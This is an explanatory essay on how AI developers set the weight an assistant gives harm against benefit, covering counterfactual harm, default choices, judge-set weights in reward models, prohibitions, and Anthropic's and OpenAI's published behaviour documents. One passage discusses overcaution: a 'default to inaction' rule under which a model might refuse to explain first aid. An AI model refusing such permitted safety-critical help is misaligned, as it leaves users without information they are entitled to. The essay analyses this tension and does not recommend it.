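The example also shows that a modest harm weight can give little protection. Multiplying the investment by 20 has an average benefit of about $2,058 and an average harm of about $158, so the harm weight has to reach about 12.9 before the assistant prefers the safe $10. With the average human λ of 1.955, the assistant would still multiply the investment, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss.

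### The causal model and the default

The main objection to counterfactual harm is that calculating it requires information developers rarely have. When a patient dies after treatment 2, we can't tell from the death whether that patient would have survived untreated. Recovery rates don't help, since they are the same for both treatments. The calculation needs a causal model of how actions lead to outcomes. Richens and colleagues show that one can calculate an upper bound on harm without a full model, but chat assistants affect people in far more varied ways than a drug dose does.

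The developer must also choose the default, which can determine how much harm an answer counts as causing. Suppose a user would have found the toxic drain recipe on a website if the assistant hadn't supplied it. The assistant's answer causes no harm compared with giving no answer, but it causes the whole injury compared with a warning that the user would have followed. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging negligence.

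The default also determines whether an omission can be a harm. An assistant that fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction harms nobody if the default is silence, but the omission counts fully as a harm if the default is what a competent pharmacist would have said. Defining harm counterfactually therefore makes the disagreement about omissions more precise but doesn't resolve it.

Richens and colleagues nevertheless argue that learning from human feedback isn't an adequate substitute. Judges could teach a reward model to penalise deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1. But if the treatments later swapped effects, the same scores would favour the one that now kills patients. More generally, they prove that for any fixed score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the best-scoring policy needlessly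 harmful, even after retraining. The proof assumes only that outcomes affect the user's well-being. It doesn't show that such changes are common, and judges who noticed one could supply new labels.

### What developers publish about weighing harm

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both combine fixed prohibitions with case-by-case judgment. Anthropic writes that its document, *Claude's Constitution*, plays a crucial role in training Claude. In a summary, Anthropic describes a list of hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. For other harms, it wants Claude to use nuanced reasoning about the values at stake.

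Anthropic says clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate, but often fail to anticipate situations. The company also has a reason for limits that doesn't depend on how people weigh harm. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it puts safety and the hard constraints ahead of Claude's wider ethical judgment mainly because its attempt to give Claude good values might fail. The constraints therefore guard against a model that has learned to weigh things badly.

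OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists minimising harm among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

OpenAI's previous *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out helping with terrorism, child abuse or weapons of mass destruction, among other things. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the new version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these "red-line principles" unchanged. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, where the harm weight matters most.

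The 2025 version's provisions on omissions are in tension. If two of its most fundamental rules conflicted, the model was to "default to inaction", which gives priority to not causing harm. But OpenAI also promised users of products such as ChatGPT easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Refusing to explain first aid would break that promise, so the model could not treat refusal as a safe default in that case.

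These documents describe intended behaviour. A company could train a model to behave that way with one score, with separate scores or without a reward model, so the documents are not evidence of how Anthropic's or OpenAI's reward models work.

### Who sets the weight when people disagree

With a single scale, the judges set the harm weight, and the developer influences it by choosing the judges and the question they answer. Suppose half the judges use a weight of 0.5 and half use a weight of 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks response A over response B about 92% of the time, and the second group does so less than 1% of the time. Together they pick A about 47% of the time. A single score fitted to those labels implies a weight of about 1.03, which is neither group's weight nor the average of the two. Hiring different judges would change that weight even if nobody had decided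 that harm should count for more or less.

Correcting a bias is also difficult on a single scale. A developer can ask judges to consider what happens to a user who gets no answer, or describe the outcomes in several ways and average the results. But the labels don't show how much of the remaining asymmetry is a mistake and how much is a moral view. Brennan and colleagues point out that an agent that learns the trade-offs people reward is aligned only to the extent that people reward appropriate conduct.

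Limiting harm instead of weighting it shifts the disagreement to which harms to limit and how much of each to allow. If the limit is on average harm, the resulting weight on harm relative to benefit depends on the reference model and other training conditions, so a limit isn't a way to copy a particular human weight.

Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as the extreme case of a strong starting assumption. Their learning agent begins with imaginary past cases and adds real ones. If it starts with one case favouring the task and one favouring the rule, and people then reward the task in 80 of 100 real cases, it will choose the task about 79% of the time. If it starts with one case for the task and 999 for the rule, the same experience raises the figure to only about 7%. Experience cannot change a true prohibition, which protects against a single ruinous act but also leaves a wrong rule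 uncorrected. Prohibitions therefore suit harms that are catastrophic and easy to define, which are also the harms people disagree about least.

With an explicit rule, the developer can give harm to the user, harm to others and irreversible harm different weights, and can remove extra weight that comes only from framing. Critics can see the numbers and argue about them. But the developer has to defend moral choices that a single scale would leave to its judges. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expresses unease about that role, explaining that training models to choose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society would mean OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Setting any default harm weight involves some of the same judgment.

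One compromise is to let different people set the weight within fixed boundaries. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within what the developers allow. A similar arrangement could let users choose how much weight to give risks that only they bear. Letting them lower the weight on harm to others would be much harder to justify. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's 2026 revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override, though other fixed rules still apply.

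The companies keep the final say over the boundaries. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, observes that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes to the document. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits the company for being open, including about generally putting its own interests ahead of users'. Publishing the constitution lets outsiders object to such choices but gives them no vote. The neighbour who might breathe in the gas is unlikely to be a judge, a developer or the user, and so has no say in the harm weight unless the developer consults people in that position.
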